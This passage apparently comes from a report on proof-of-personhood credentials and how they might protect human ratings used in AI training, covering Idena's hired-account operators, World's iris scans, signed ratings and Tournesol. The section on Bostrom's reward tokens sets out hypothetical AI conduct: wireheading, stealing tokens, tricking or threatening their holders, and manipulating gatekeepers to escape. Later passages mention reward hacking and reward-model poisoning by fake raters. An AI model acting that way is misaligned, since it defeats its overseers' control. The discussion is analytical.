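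Every comparison carries a small risk that two different people will appear to match. Let f be that risk, the false-match rate, and let N be the number of people enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the system wrongly rejects an honest newcomer is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−N·f)

With 10 million people enrolled and a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison, an honest newcomer gets an average of 0.01 false matches, so the system rejects about 1% of honest newcomers. At a rate of one in a million, the average is 10 and the system rejects nearly all of them.

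| False-match rate | Rejected with 10 million enrolled | Rejected with 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.995% | practically all |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.1% |

People who enroll early are compared with fewer others, so the average newcomer's chance of a false match is lower than the ten-millionth person's. Ten million people form about 50 trillion pairs, so a false-match rate of one in a billion comparisons would produce roughly 50,000 false matches by the time the ten-millionth person enrolled.

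The same arithmetic shows why a face scan can be good enough for unlocking a phone but too inaccurate for finding duplicates. A phone compares each face only with its owner's, so an error rate of one in a million is excellent. At that rate, checking one new person against 10 million faces would produce about 10 false matches on average.

Irises do better, but a single eye may not be enough. WorldDAO gives a false-match rate of one in 100 million for one iris system and a conservative estimate of one in a million for scans outdoors. Suppose the issuer rejects a newcomer only if both irises match the same earlier person. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the outdoor rate falls to one in a trillion, which would be low enough even with a billion people enrolled.

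A system tuned to make fewer false matches misses more duplicates. WorldDAO's outdoor estimate assumes that the system fails to recognise a returning eye 0.5% of the time. Someone trying to enrol twice would get through if either eye failed to match, which would happen about 1% of the time. If each attempt were independent, that person could expect to succeed after about a hundred attempts, so the issuer would also need to notice people who keep coming back.

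An invented eye is harder to catch because it matches nobody already enrolled, so the server would accept it as new. The issuer has to detect it at the camera. According to Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci-fi dystopia*, the Orb photographs eyes from several angles and at several wavelengths to detect fakes, and a secure chip signs each iris code. Anyone who extracted the signing key from an Orb could generate iris codes on a computer and enrol people who don't exist.

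Generative AI is a more immediate threat to selfies than to Orb scans. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI tools could already produce a realistic selfie of a person holding what looks like a driving licence. An attacker at an Orb still has to put something physical in front of the camera. Buterin warns that this requirement may not deter attackers if the credentials become valuable enough, and imagines them growing replica body parts.

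An iris scan shows that a living person whose eyes were not already in the database stood in front of a trusted device. It excludes some people with eye injuries, anyone who can't reach an Orb, and anyone unwilling to have their eyes scanned. Adler and colleagues add that biometric systems may make more errors for some demographic groups than for others.

### Government documents

Many passports and some national identity cards contain a chip that a phone can read at close range. The issuing state digitally signs the data on the chip, so software can check that the data are genuine. The software can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the holder has a valid document, or is over 18, without revealing anything else. World's ProveKit software creates such proofs on the user's own device. The Block reports that in World's tests this took seconds on a typical phone and less than 30 seconds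 on a cheap one. Another system, ZKPassport, accepts passports from more than 120 countries, according to IPTF.

AI can imitate a photograph of a passport, but the picture doesn't contain the state's digital signature. Checks that rely on uploaded images are therefore much weaker than checks of the signature, and they leave copies of the documents behind. In late August 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, which appeared to have come from an identity-verification company.

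A document-based credential is only as reliable as the state's register. Buterin points out that a hostile government could print millions of fake identities, and that someone with two citizenships can get two passports. A renewed passport often has a new number, so unless the issuer also checks some detail that stays the same, a person could enrol again after each renewal. Requiring documents also excludes people who have no official identity documents, whom Adler and colleagues number at about 850 million. Even people who have a document may be excluded if it lacks a readable chip.

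### Meeting in person

In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed pseudonym parties, which require no documents or scans. Everyone who wants a credential goes into a gathering before a fixed time, when the organisers close the entrance. Each person receives one credential on the way out, without having to give a name. If several towns hold gatherings at the same time, nobody can attend two.

This comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions. The test takes place everywhere at once, and the resource it measures is a body, which a rich attacker has only one of, like anyone else. The organisers have to repeat the event regularly so that newcomers can join. They have no record of who attended before, so tokens from one gathering should expire at the next.

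A token shows that its first holder was one physical person in one place at a certain time. Better AI-generated text and video would not help attackers fake this, because they would need robots that could pass as people in a crowd. They could more easily pay real people to attend and hand over their tokens, or bribe an organiser to give out extras. The method excludes people who are ill, live too far away, or are working or looking after someone at that time. An AI developer who wanted raters in many countries would have to choose one time for all of them, which would be the middle of the night for some.

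### Vouching by acquaintances

In a web of trust, existing members vouch for newcomers they know. The first members qualify in some other way, such as showing a document or attending a gathering. Buterin names Circles as one of the largest such networks in operation.

Vouching is good evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that they have only one account, because colleagues and neighbours can each vouch in good faith for the same person under a different name. Douceur showed that if a system has C honest members, requires q of them to vouch for each account, and doesn't coordinate the timing of their checks, a single attacker can obtain C/q accounts, rounded down. With 10,000 honest members and five needed to vouch for each account, the attacker can obtain 2,000 accounts.

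An attacker who controls five accepted accounts in this system can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. Issuers therefore look for groups of accounts whose pattern of connections seems artificial. They may also consider location and device use, or add a biometric check, though this check could put off people who chose vouching to avoid one.

AI makes it easier to run many convincing personas that befriend a network's members over months, so a member's word that a newcomer is real is much weaker evidence if the two have met only online than if they have met in person. Real people who know few members have trouble getting in.

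### Puzzles and payments

A CAPTCHA, the test with distorted letters or pictures, is meant to prove that a human is present. It can't show that the human is a new one, because the same person can solve many tests. Adler and colleagues judged CAPTCHAs inadequate against sophisticated AI in 2024. Even before then, bots could send the puzzles to paid human solvers for a fraction of a cent each. Making the puzzles harder also shuts out more people with poor eyesight or other disabilities.

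The computational puzzles that Douceur analysed show only that someone spent computing time, which an attacker can rent. Account fees have a similar weakness, because someone with a hundred times the money can buy a hundred times the accounts. Buterin observes that the $8 monthly price of a verification mark on Twitter was too low to prevent much abuse. Fees also exclude people who can't afford them or can't pay online.

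### Why accept more than one issuer?

All these methods exclude somebody, so a service that wants a broad range of raters has a reason to accept several kinds of credential. But if it accepts three issuers and each gives Ana one credential, she can open three accounts. The service can't link them through her pseudonyms, because each comes from an unrelated secret. Casting the 21 extra votes that reversed the earlier 60–40 split would take 21 people if the service accepted one issuer, but only seven if it accepted three.

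Adler and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the overlap. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could privately check with each other whether a card has already been used. A service could also choose issuers that cover different populations, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Neither method is perfect, but they still prefer several issuers to one. A sole issuer could exclude people from every service at once, and anyone who distrusted it would have no alternative. They also regard three accounts per person as far easier to manage than a hundred.

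Buterin argues that a strict limit of one identity per person is itself harmful. Many people keep a public account and a separate pseudonymous one, which they couldn't do if each service allowed only one account. The limit also makes coercion easier, because a government or employer that knows everyone has exactly one identity can demand to see everything done under it. Zero-knowledge proofs don't protect someone who has been forced to hand over the secret behind their identity. Accepting several kinds of credential makes mistakes less serious, because a person whose eyes can't be scanned may have a passport, and a stateless person may have friends who can vouch for them.

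He proposes that N identities should ideally cost N² times as much as one. He reasons that someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and has ten times as much to gain from each, so their incentive to manipulate a vote is a hundred times greater. If the first credential cost $10, the invented price used earlier, 21 would cost $4,410 instead of $210, while a second identity for private use would add only $30.

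Buterin admits that this ideal is difficult to achieve. He thinks a mixture of issuers comes close, because most people can easily get one or two kinds of identity, but each additional kind is harder to get. The mixture would stop working if one issuer approached 100% of the market, since services could then require that issuer's credential and accept no others.

The argument from pseudonymity is weaker for AI training than for social media, because a rater whose choices only the developer sees has little need for a second account on the same project. The arguments about exclusion and coercion still apply. However, the rising price affects only an attacker who collects identities personally. An attacker who pays 21 strangers $10 each for their credentials still spends $210.

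## How have proof-of-personhood schemes held up in use?

People have paid strangers to pass a personhood test and then taken control of the accounts. The best-documented case is Idena, a blockchain network that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. It used no documents or body scans.

### Idena's puzzle sessions

All Idena members had to log in at the same moment every one to three weeks and solve six picture puzzles within two minutes. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two arrangements, only one of which formed a story that made sense to a person. Members made the puzzles. A newcomer needed an invitation and had to pass four sessions to gain full status.

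The sessions applied Douceur's rule that a service must test all its accounts at once. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, estimate from anecdotal evidence that an unusually quick person could keep up two accounts, or very rarely three. They found that bots failed to create fake accounts throughout their study period, which ended in May 2022, though they expected that later AI models might do better. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen*, counted 4,012 validated identities in the first year. Membership peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022.

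Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each account's rewards. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, but doing so cancelled the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore withdraw the money right after the sale, leaving the buyer with an unverified account. The buyer would also have had to pass a new set of puzzles every few weeks.

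### Twenty-three operators

Some operators avoided both problems by hiring people instead of buying accounts. They recruited members, kept the secret keys, and paid them to turn up and solve the puzzles. Some handed out altered versions of Idena's software that hid the key from the user. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that they had found more than 500 people willing to take part for payment in local currency. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts.

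The rewards were small but far above local wages. The median was $14 per account per session, for about 15 minutes' work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator paying the Russian rate would have spent about 55 cents on those 15 minutes and kept the rest of the $14, minus the cost of running the accounts.

Idena first put watermarks on the puzzles to warn the hired members, but very few took back their accounts. In March 2021 it let groups register openly as pools, each with one vote. This made many groups visible but also cheaper to run, because a pool needed only one computer permanently connected to the network instead of one per account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

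Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 Idena pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, and found signs in each that the operator held the members' keys. For example, many accounts made the same transaction at the same moment and passed their earnings to the operator. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools had only 23 operators. In May 2022 those 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled 19% of the accounts.

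The blockchain records transactions but not private arrangements, so some members may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this was uncommon. They found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from customers, and the operators of about 14% of the network's accounts openly admitted paying people. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. The group's 40% figure may be too low, because they did not analyse 84 medium-sized pools that held another fifth of the accounts.

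Whether the members were deceived makes little difference to a vote count. Suppose an AI developer had used Idena's members as raters in May 2022, and the three largest operators had made all their accounts choose B. If the other 81% of accounts had split 60–40 for A, B would have won by about 51% to 49%. The three operators would have reversed the other accounts' preference even though a different living person had passed the test for nearly every account. If all 23 operators had made their accounts choose B, B would have won by 64 to 36.

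Raters can be distinct people without being independent. A Bradley–Terry fit treats each comparison as separate evidence, so nineteen ratings that follow one instruction are counted as nineteen pieces of evidence when they are really one. A personhood credential can't detect this because it only verifies that the raters are different people.

Idena's rule of one vote per pool limited the operators' political power. Accounts outside the pools were 27% of the total in May 2022 but had 89% of the votes. The rule worked because pooling saved operators money, which gave them a reason to declare their pools. An operator who wanted to influence ratings would have no such reason and would keep the accounts separate.

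### World's growth and its payments

World, the iris-scanning project, is more than a thousand times the size of Idena at its largest. It passed 10 million verified people in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. Axios reported that the company's figure was about 17.9 million by April 2026. At that pace, roughly half a million new people a month, World would need more than 150 years to reach its goal of a billion users.

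Some of the larger totals in circulation include people who have never been scanned. In April 2025, World's blockchain account announced 26.1 million World IDs, but Protos reported in *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* that only 12.35 million of the holders had been to an Orb.

The verified population is also unevenly spread across countries. When the worldwide total was almost 3 million, Argentina had 500,000, or about one in six, according to Biometric Update. In June 2025, Fortune listed Mexico, Germany, Japan, Korea, Portugal and Thailand among the countries where people had signed up. In 2026, North America had about 1.1 million of the 17.9 million verified people. A developer who accepted only Orb-verified raters would draw on a population very unlike the users of most AI products.

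Many people enrolled for the money. World gives new members its own cryptocurrency, WLD, where the law allows it. Biometric Update, citing the newspaper El País, reported that about 400,000 people in Spain had been scanned by March 2024, when the coins were worth around $80 per person. By October 2026 WLD had lost about 95% of its peak value.

Someone who enrols for the coins may not care about the credential and may be glad to sell it. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 press reports that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified World accounts obtained from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Another report alleged that the price was once $30. Nobody has published a reliable count of the accounts sold. At $30 each, the 21 credentials that reversed the 60–40 split among 100 raters would cost $630, and the 2,001 needed against 10,000 raters would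 cost about $60,000.

As a partial remedy for ID sales, World's early white paper proposed letting people return to an Orb to have their World ID reissued. A buyer would then risk losing the ID if the seller went back. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that World had not introduced this as of December 2023. They also doubt that stopping sales would be enough, because hiring members flourished in Idena after the network made sales unattractive.

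A smaller scheme, Proof of Humanity, requires applicants to submit a video and a refundable deposit. An existing member must vouch for them, and any member can then challenge the application before an online court. Even so, someone submitted evidence to that court accusing a member of running extra accounts under false identities (sock puppets).

### What have regulators objected to?

Several authorities have objected to the payments as well as the scans. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had used coins to induce people to consent. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds in October 2025. Brazil's data-protection authority barred the company in January 2025 from offering cryptocurrency or any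 other compensation for a scan. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had told World in May 2024 to stop scanning altogether, having found its collection of face and iris images excessive.

Authorities in Spain and Portugal suspended World in March 2024 after complaints that it had scanned minors. Spain's National Court refused the company's request to lift Spain's suspension, holding that the public interest in protecting personal data outweighed the company's mainly economic interest, according to the court's statement (Audiencia Nacional, 2024). That June, the company agreed to stay out of Spain until the German authority that oversees it in the EU finished an investigation. It has since resumed scanning in Portugal.

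World planned to return to Spain in February 2026, starting in Barcelona. On 13 February the Spanish data-protection authority, the AEPD, warned that the plan could break EU law. PPC Land explains that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law. Three days later the authority announced that the relaunch had been postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

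World uses iris codes to detect people enrolling a second time. In December 2024 the Bavarian data-protection authority reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for keeping these codes unencrypted from July 2023 to May 2024. It also ordered the foundation to erase codes that its European operation had collected up to 13 December 2024. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data-protection authorities, has published the order, which takes effect only once the decision is final. World appealed to a court in Ansbach and could keep operating in the meantime. It later paused its German operations, citing an overhaul of its scanning stations rather than the order, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*.

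Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, replied that the German decision was about methods the company had abandoned. Biometric Update reported that World now encrypts each iris code, splits it into three pieces held in different places and deletes the original. Kieran's reply is a stronger answer to the reprimand than to the erasure order, which covers codes collected as late as seven months after the change. The company has also said it stores no personal or biometric data and that a person's verification information stays on their phone.

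This dispute involves a conflict between protecting privacy and counting each person only once. If World erases every piece of a person's iris code at their request, that person can enrol again and will then have two credentials unless World also cancels the old one. EU law gives people a right to have their data erased, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that nobody can ever register twice.

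### Zoom and the financial firms

In October 2026 World began selling verification to employers on a larger scale. Since 18 October, companies using Zoom have been able to display a badge beside meeting participants who pass a World ID check. According to Torpey, the check compares the photograph the Orb took at enrolment, a selfie taken in World's app, and frames from the participant's Zoom video. If all three match, the badge stays on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if the employer chooses.

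Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, describes the badge as a sign that people are human and are who they claim to be. The badge supports the second claim only if the employer knows whose account it is, because the three images show the same face but none carries a name. Still, at the moment of the check, the match is much stronger evidence than an old credential alone, because it links the enrolled person to the one on camera.

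World presented the product as part of a package for banks, but named no bank as a customer. Its first partners include the investment firms Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Bain Capital's crypto arm and Pantera have also bought WLD, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand because they stand to gain if World succeeds. World also offers to install Orbs in clients' offices to enrol their staff. Those staff would face pressure from an employer instead of an offer of coins, and may find it no easier to refuse.

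### State identity cards

Idena and World both paid people to join, which makes it hard to tell how much of their trouble came from the payments. Governments run identity systems that people join without being paid. According to the World Bank, at least 132 countries have national systems that support some form of digital identity check for in-person services.

Estonia has one of the longest records of using such a system online. Since 2002 its identity cards have carried a chip that the holder unlocks with PIN codes rather than a face or iris scan. The state's population register ensures that each person has one identity. Estonians have used the cards to vote online since 2005, and they cast about half of all votes that way in the March 2023 parliamentary election. The card doesn't meet Adler and colleagues' definition of a personhood credential, because it gives every service the holder's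 name and national number.

The most serious known failure of Estonia's digital ID system was a technical defect that researchers found in 2017. The chips in about 750,000 cards generated weak cryptographic keys, and an attacker with enough computing power might have calculated the secret keys from the public ones. This defect in one issuer's technology put most of the country's digital identities at risk at once. The state blocked the affected certificates until people updated them.

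A cardholder can also give the card and its PINs to someone else, as Idena's members did with their keys. Estonia makes this less useful for buying votes by letting people vote online as often as they like and counting only the last vote, which a paper vote overrides. Someone who buys or coerces a vote therefore can't be sure it will count. An AI developer could likewise let raters withdraw ratings, but only until it trains a model on them.

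### What does a proof delegated to an AI agent show?

In March 2026, World released AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Unchained reported that World later opened the system to individuals, who can link it to agents such as Claude Code or Codex.

The agent's owner, who must already have visited an Orb, first registers a digital wallet in AgentBook, a public list that links the wallet's address to a verified human. This registration happens only once, according to the documentation of Browserbase, a service that runs web browsers for agents. The agent then signs its own requests with the wallet's secret key. A website checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds an anonymous code for the person behind it.

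Proof of personhood is useful for counting people rather than agents. AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, gives agents backed by a verified human three free emails and charges them a cent for each one after that. If a service counts by the person's code instead of by wallet, someone with a hundred agents gets no more than someone with one. Self, another proof-of-personhood system, links an agent's key to its owner's passport instead of an Orb scan.

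A valid proof shows that somebody using a verified account registered this wallet at some earlier time, and that whoever holds the wallet's key has now signed this request. The person authorised the agent to act for them, possibly months ago, and may know nothing about a particular purchase. The Paypers therefore claims too much when it describes AgentKit as a way to check that a real human authorises an agent's purchasing decisions. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* treats who sent an agent and whether that person authorised what it is trying to do as separate questions.

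Suppose RateLab accepts ratings from agents. On Monday Ana, the rater from the last section, reads two answers, prefers B and tells her agent to submit that choice. On Tuesday, while she is asleep, the agent compares two answers and picks B itself. Both times RateLab receives the letter B with a valid signature from the same key. Better cryptography wouldn't help RateLab tell the two ratings apart, because the signature depends on the key and the message, and neither shows how the choice was made.

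To learn more, RateLab would need evidence from Ana at the time of the rating. World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to show that a human approved particular actions by an AI system. Such a tool could ask Ana to confirm each rating on her phone. Her confirmation would be evidence that somebody with access to the phone had agreed to the rating, but she could still approve whatever the agent suggested without reading either answer.

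## How would proof of personhood be built into AI training, and who has tried?

No AI developer is known to have published a training run in which raters used personhood credentials, so there is no comparison of models trained with and without them. The necessary parts exist, mostly in systems built for other purposes, such as moderating anonymous forums. The design below is pieced together from those parts, and nobody is known to use it as a whole.

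### From joining to training

Suppose Ana joins RateLab to compare outputs for an AI developer. Her phone proves that she holds a credential from an accepted issuer, and RateLab opens an account under a pseudonym computed from her secret and the name of the rating project. RateLab has to use exactly the same project name everywhere, as Parity, a blockchain software company, stresses for its own personhood proofs. If the website used one name and the phone app another, Ana would have two pseudonyms and could rate everything twice. A separate pseudonym for each project protects her privacy better than one for the whole company, but a ban then lasts only as long as the project.

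RateLab limits how many ratings it accepts from each pseudonym. Suppose the developer needs 100,000 comparisons. With a limit of 500 per person, 200 raters are enough, but one dishonest rater can supply 0.5% of the data. That share corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, though not the language model trained against it. With a limit of five, one person's share falls to 0.005%, but RateLab has to recruit 20,000 people. The limit could also depend on reputation. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of anonymous Wikipedia editing, with one edit a day for most users and ten for those with a high reputation score.

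Each time Ana rates, her phone signs a short record of the prompt, the two answers, her choice, the date and the version of the instructions she followed. Anyone with the record can check that her key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. *Reward models need reward-model QA*, a blog post by the digital-identity software company Ontology, recommends signed and dated ratings so that outside auditors can check how a dataset was made.

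If a corrupt employee of a data vendor flipped other people's labels, the altered records would fail the signature check. But as with the ratings from Ana's agent, the signatures would not show who made the judgement, and Parity acknowledges a similar limit to its own proofs.

The employee could also delete inconvenient ratings. To make deletions detectable, RateLab can give Ana a receipt for each rating, hash all the signed ratings into a Merkle tree before training starts, and publish the root. Ana can then ask for the chain of hashes that connects her rating to the root, which has 17 steps for 100,000 ratings. If RateLab can't produce the chain, her rating is missing from the tree.

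The published root doesn't prove that the developer trained on this set and nothing else. An auditor would have to inspect or repeat the training run to check. Publishing the root would still improve on earlier practice. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) criticised developers for not always documenting or sharing how they adjusted for differences between raters.

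### Why can't a developer simply withdraw a bad rating?

RateLab also needs a rule for ratings that turn out to be bought, copied or machine-made. It can ban the pseudonym that submitted them, void all of that pseudonym's ratings and withhold payment. If RateLab accepts only one issuer, Ana can't return to the same project under a new pseudonym.

Voiding the ratings doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. If the developer in the earlier example deletes the 30 fake votes for B and refits the reward model, A regains its lead, but the language model trained against the old rewards still favours B. The developer can't just subtract the effect of the fake votes, since every later training step started from parameters those votes had already shifted.

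Ontology says a developer in this position can retrain, give the affected ratings a different weight, or accept them. Changing the weight helps only if the developer also retrains, which can be expensive. Suppose a developer collects ratings in 14 stages, as Meta did for Llama 2, and learns after the last stage that some of the ratings in stage 3 were fraudulent. The record shows the last version of the model from before the fraud, but restarting from that version means repeating 12 stages of training. The honest ratings from the later stages are also less useful, because those raters were comparing answers written by affected models.

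Catching the fraud earlier would be cheaper. RateLab could hold every batch for 30 days and look for suspicious patterns before releasing it, though training would then use slightly older comparisons.

### How much can the developer know about Ana?

A personhood credential shows only that Ana is a person, and developers usually want to know more. What else they want to know depends on the purpose of the ratings, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three. If raters extend the developer's judgement, the developer needs to know how reliably they apply its standards. If they provide evidence about some question, such as whether an answer gives financial advice, their expertise matters. If they have the authority to decide how the system should behave, as in public-input projects such as Collective Constitutional AI, the developer needs to know whom they represent.

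Together, these details can identify a rater. Suppose RateLab has 10,000 raters, of whom 2% live in Portugal and 1% are doctors. If the two traits are independent, only about two raters are doctors in Portugal, so a developer who learns both facts about Ana has nearly identified her.

Additional anonymous credentials would at least hide Ana's name and licence number. A medical board could issue her a credential linked to the same secret as her personhood credential, and her phone could then prove that the person behind her pseudonym is a licensed doctor. Without the link, she could use a friend's licence. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines personhood credentials, which can include details such as age or affiliation, with credentials that people issue to one another as a record of reputation and real-world dealings. To prove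 her country, Ana could use something like zk-creds, a system described in the dissertation *Zero-knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* that builds anonymous credentials from existing government documents.

A rare combination of traits can identify a rater even when cryptography hides their name, so RateLab should ask for the least specific fact that is good enough. For example, "health professional in Europe" would describe many more of its raters than "doctor in Portugal".

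A rater's track record is harder to keep anonymous because it builds up over many ratings. Ontology's *Verifying humans without watching them* (2026) promotes credentials that let contributors to AI training data prove they are human without revealing biographical details. Yet the company's post on reward models recommends a permanent identifier for each rater, which would let a third party trace all of that rater's work across projects and vendors. Adler and colleagues require separate pseudonyms, which are meant to prevent this kind of tracking.

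Shih and colleagues built a system that lets users have a reputation without a permanent identifier. In a version for ratings, Ana's phone would store her reputation score, and RateLab would hold only a commitment to it. Her phone would send a one-time ticket with each rating. If RateLab later judged the rating careless, it would post a penalty against that ticket on a public board. Before Ana could rate again, her phone would have to prove in zero knowledge that it had recently checked the board, applied every penalty against her and still had a high enough score. RateLab would never learn whose score it had lowered. Shih and colleagues report that the user's device can produce such a proof in less than a second in realistic conditions, and that the server can check it in less than four milliseconds.

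This is probably too much anonymity for training data. If RateLab can't link Ana's ratings to one another, it can't look for odd patterns in her votes, and catching one fraudulent rating doesn't reveal the other 499. *Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people adopt new, unlinkable personas whenever they like while still facing penalties for abuse. That suits a discussion forum, but a rater with several personas could vote for B under each of them. A better compromise for ratings would be one pseudonym per project and a zero-knowledge proof of the reputation the rater has earned elsewhere.

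Weighting ratings by reputation creates further problems. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that developers should give more weight to reliable raters, and suggests software that automatically removes "consistently biased actors". But if reliable raters count three times as much as others, an attacker who buys a reliable rater's account gets three times as much influence as from an ordinary account. Somebody also has to decide which raters are biased and which merely hold a minority view.

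### Bostrom's reward tokens

The idea of a reward that an AI can't forge is older than RLHF for language models. In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to receive "cryptographic reward tokens". John Danaher, summarizing the chapter for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, describes the tokens as strings of numbers that the operators would create in advance, store securely and destroy if the AI tried to take them. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, the cryptography is meant to stop the AI from wireheading, which means giving itself the reward instead of earning it.

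Bostrom also wants to make long-term plots unattractive. In his example, the first token gives the AI 99% of the greatest satisfaction it could have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. On a scale from 0 to 1, one token is worth 0.99 and two are worth 0.9999. Suppose that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, cooperating carries a risk below 1%, and a lost token means no more will follow. A cooperating AI can expect more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone. A defecting AI can expect at most 0.98, even if success would bring it unlimited tokens, so cooperating is slightly better.

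A capable system couldn't guess a long random number, but it might steal the tokens, or trick or threaten the people who hold them. Bostrom raises a similar worry about an AI confined to a box, which might manipulate its human gatekeepers into letting it out. He also doubts the scheme because the AI might distrust its operators, or fear that someone will replace them, and take dangerous precautions to secure its supply of tokens. He adds that the operators might not be able to tell whether the AI's work was good for them.

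That last doubt applies to signed ratings too. If a model's answer misleads Ana into approving it, her signature is still valid. The rest of Bostrom's argument is harder to apply, because it relies on an AI that wants tokens and weighs the risk of losing them. In RLHF, the developer uses ratings to adjust the model's parameters. Signing the ratings protects them from tampering but doesn't give the model a reason to behave well.

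### Can a platform count unverified people a little?

Tournesol, a platform that ranks YouTube videos, has several parts of the reconstructed design. Its users compare two videos and indicate which one they would recommend more widely. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) aim to build a trustworthy set of human judgements for training algorithms. They wanted proof of personhood for every account but knew of no reliable way to get it on a large scale. Instead, they settled for email addresses from domains where it is hard to create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's but not Gmail's. They acknowledged that this rule excludes most potential contributors.

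Tournesol therefore also lets members vouch for one another. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, a paper they revised in 2024, describe how the platform limits abuse of this. A member with a verified email address has a trust score of 1. If that member vouches for n other people, each of them receives

0.8 / (5 + n)

Someone who vouches for five fake accounts gives each a score of 0.08, or 0.4 in total. Vouching for 95 gives each 0.008, or 0.76 in total. The fake accounts could also vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that a member's vouches can never add more than four times the member's own score. A dishonest member can therefore multiply their influence by at most five, whereas a simple web of trust has no such limit.

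Accounts that nobody has vouched for still have some influence. For each video, the extra weight given to accounts with little or no trust can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who rated it. If ten fully trusted members have rated a video publicly, all the accounts with no trust have a combined weight of at most 3. An attacker can't exceed this limit by opening more accounts, but can crowd out honest newcomers, who share the same allowance.

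An AI developer could weight thumbs-up ratings the way Tournesol does, giving full weight to users with a credential and a small shared allowance to everyone else. This would avoid excluding people who can't or won't get a credential. However, Tournesol scores videos, so its results don't show how the method would affect a trained language model.

### Voting on goals and choosing between models

Some proposals would have verified people choose an AI's goals as well as rate its outputs. *Using Consensus Mechanisms as an approach to Alignment* (Prometheus, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two connected networks. In the first, a system like Worldcoin verifies participants from around the world, who set measurable targets with deadlines, such as reducing malaria by a certain percentage. In the second, people predict which policies will meet the targets and whether the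 public will approve of each policy immediately afterwards, a year later, ten years later and so on indefinitely. An AI learns continuously from these predictions and tries to forecast how people will rate policies.

Prometheus hopes that the endless series of ratings will discourage deception, because deceiving people would never be completely safe for the AI. But most of the ratings would come too late to be useful for training. An AI trained in 2027 could learn from people's guesses about approval in 2127, but not from the approval itself.

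Prometheus calls proxy goals, where the AI pursues something that only correlates with approval, "easily the biggest concern", and expects frequent new ratings to correct the AI. The post puts the chance that the AI would hack its reward at about 5%, and considers it more likely that people would gradually get worse at judging what they approve of. Verifying the participants would not help with either problem, since real people can also approve of a misleading proxy or lose the ability to judge. A comment on the related post *Slaying the Hydra toward a new game board for AI* adds that prediction markets can't handle extinction properly, because nobody would be alive afterwards. Prometheus does not explain how anyone would carry out the chosen policies, and calls the approach "kind of awful", though no worse than most others at the time.

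The Ethereum Foundation has piloted a more modest idea called distilled human judgment, which needs only a small amount of human input. It works as if a teacher had 1,000 assignments to grade but time for only 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the model that best matches the teacher's 100 grades is used to grade the rest. The models' developers don't know which assignments the teacher graded, so they have to try to get the grades right on all of them.

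In one pilot, competing models divide funding among about 4,300 open-source software projects that are important to Ethereum. Some 50 to 70 jurors compare pairs of projects, judging which matters more to a third project and by how much. The organisers score each model by its squared error against the jurors' answers and combine the most accurate models to set the final shares. Buterin committed more than $170,000 for the projects.

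With so few jurors, organisers could check each one individually, so they would have little need for anonymous credentials. But each juror has a lot of influence. If 50 jurors each answer the same number of questions, one bribed juror supplies 2% of the data that selects the winning models. The method also relies on the models agreeing with the jurors on questions the jurors never answered.

Another pilot offered $20,000 in prizes for models that could identify Sybil accounts among more than 10,000 cryptocurrency wallets. People had labelled each wallet with the probability that it was fake. A developer could use such a model alongside credentials, but neither pilot tested whether verifying the human judges improves the results.

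### What do the blockchain projects offer?

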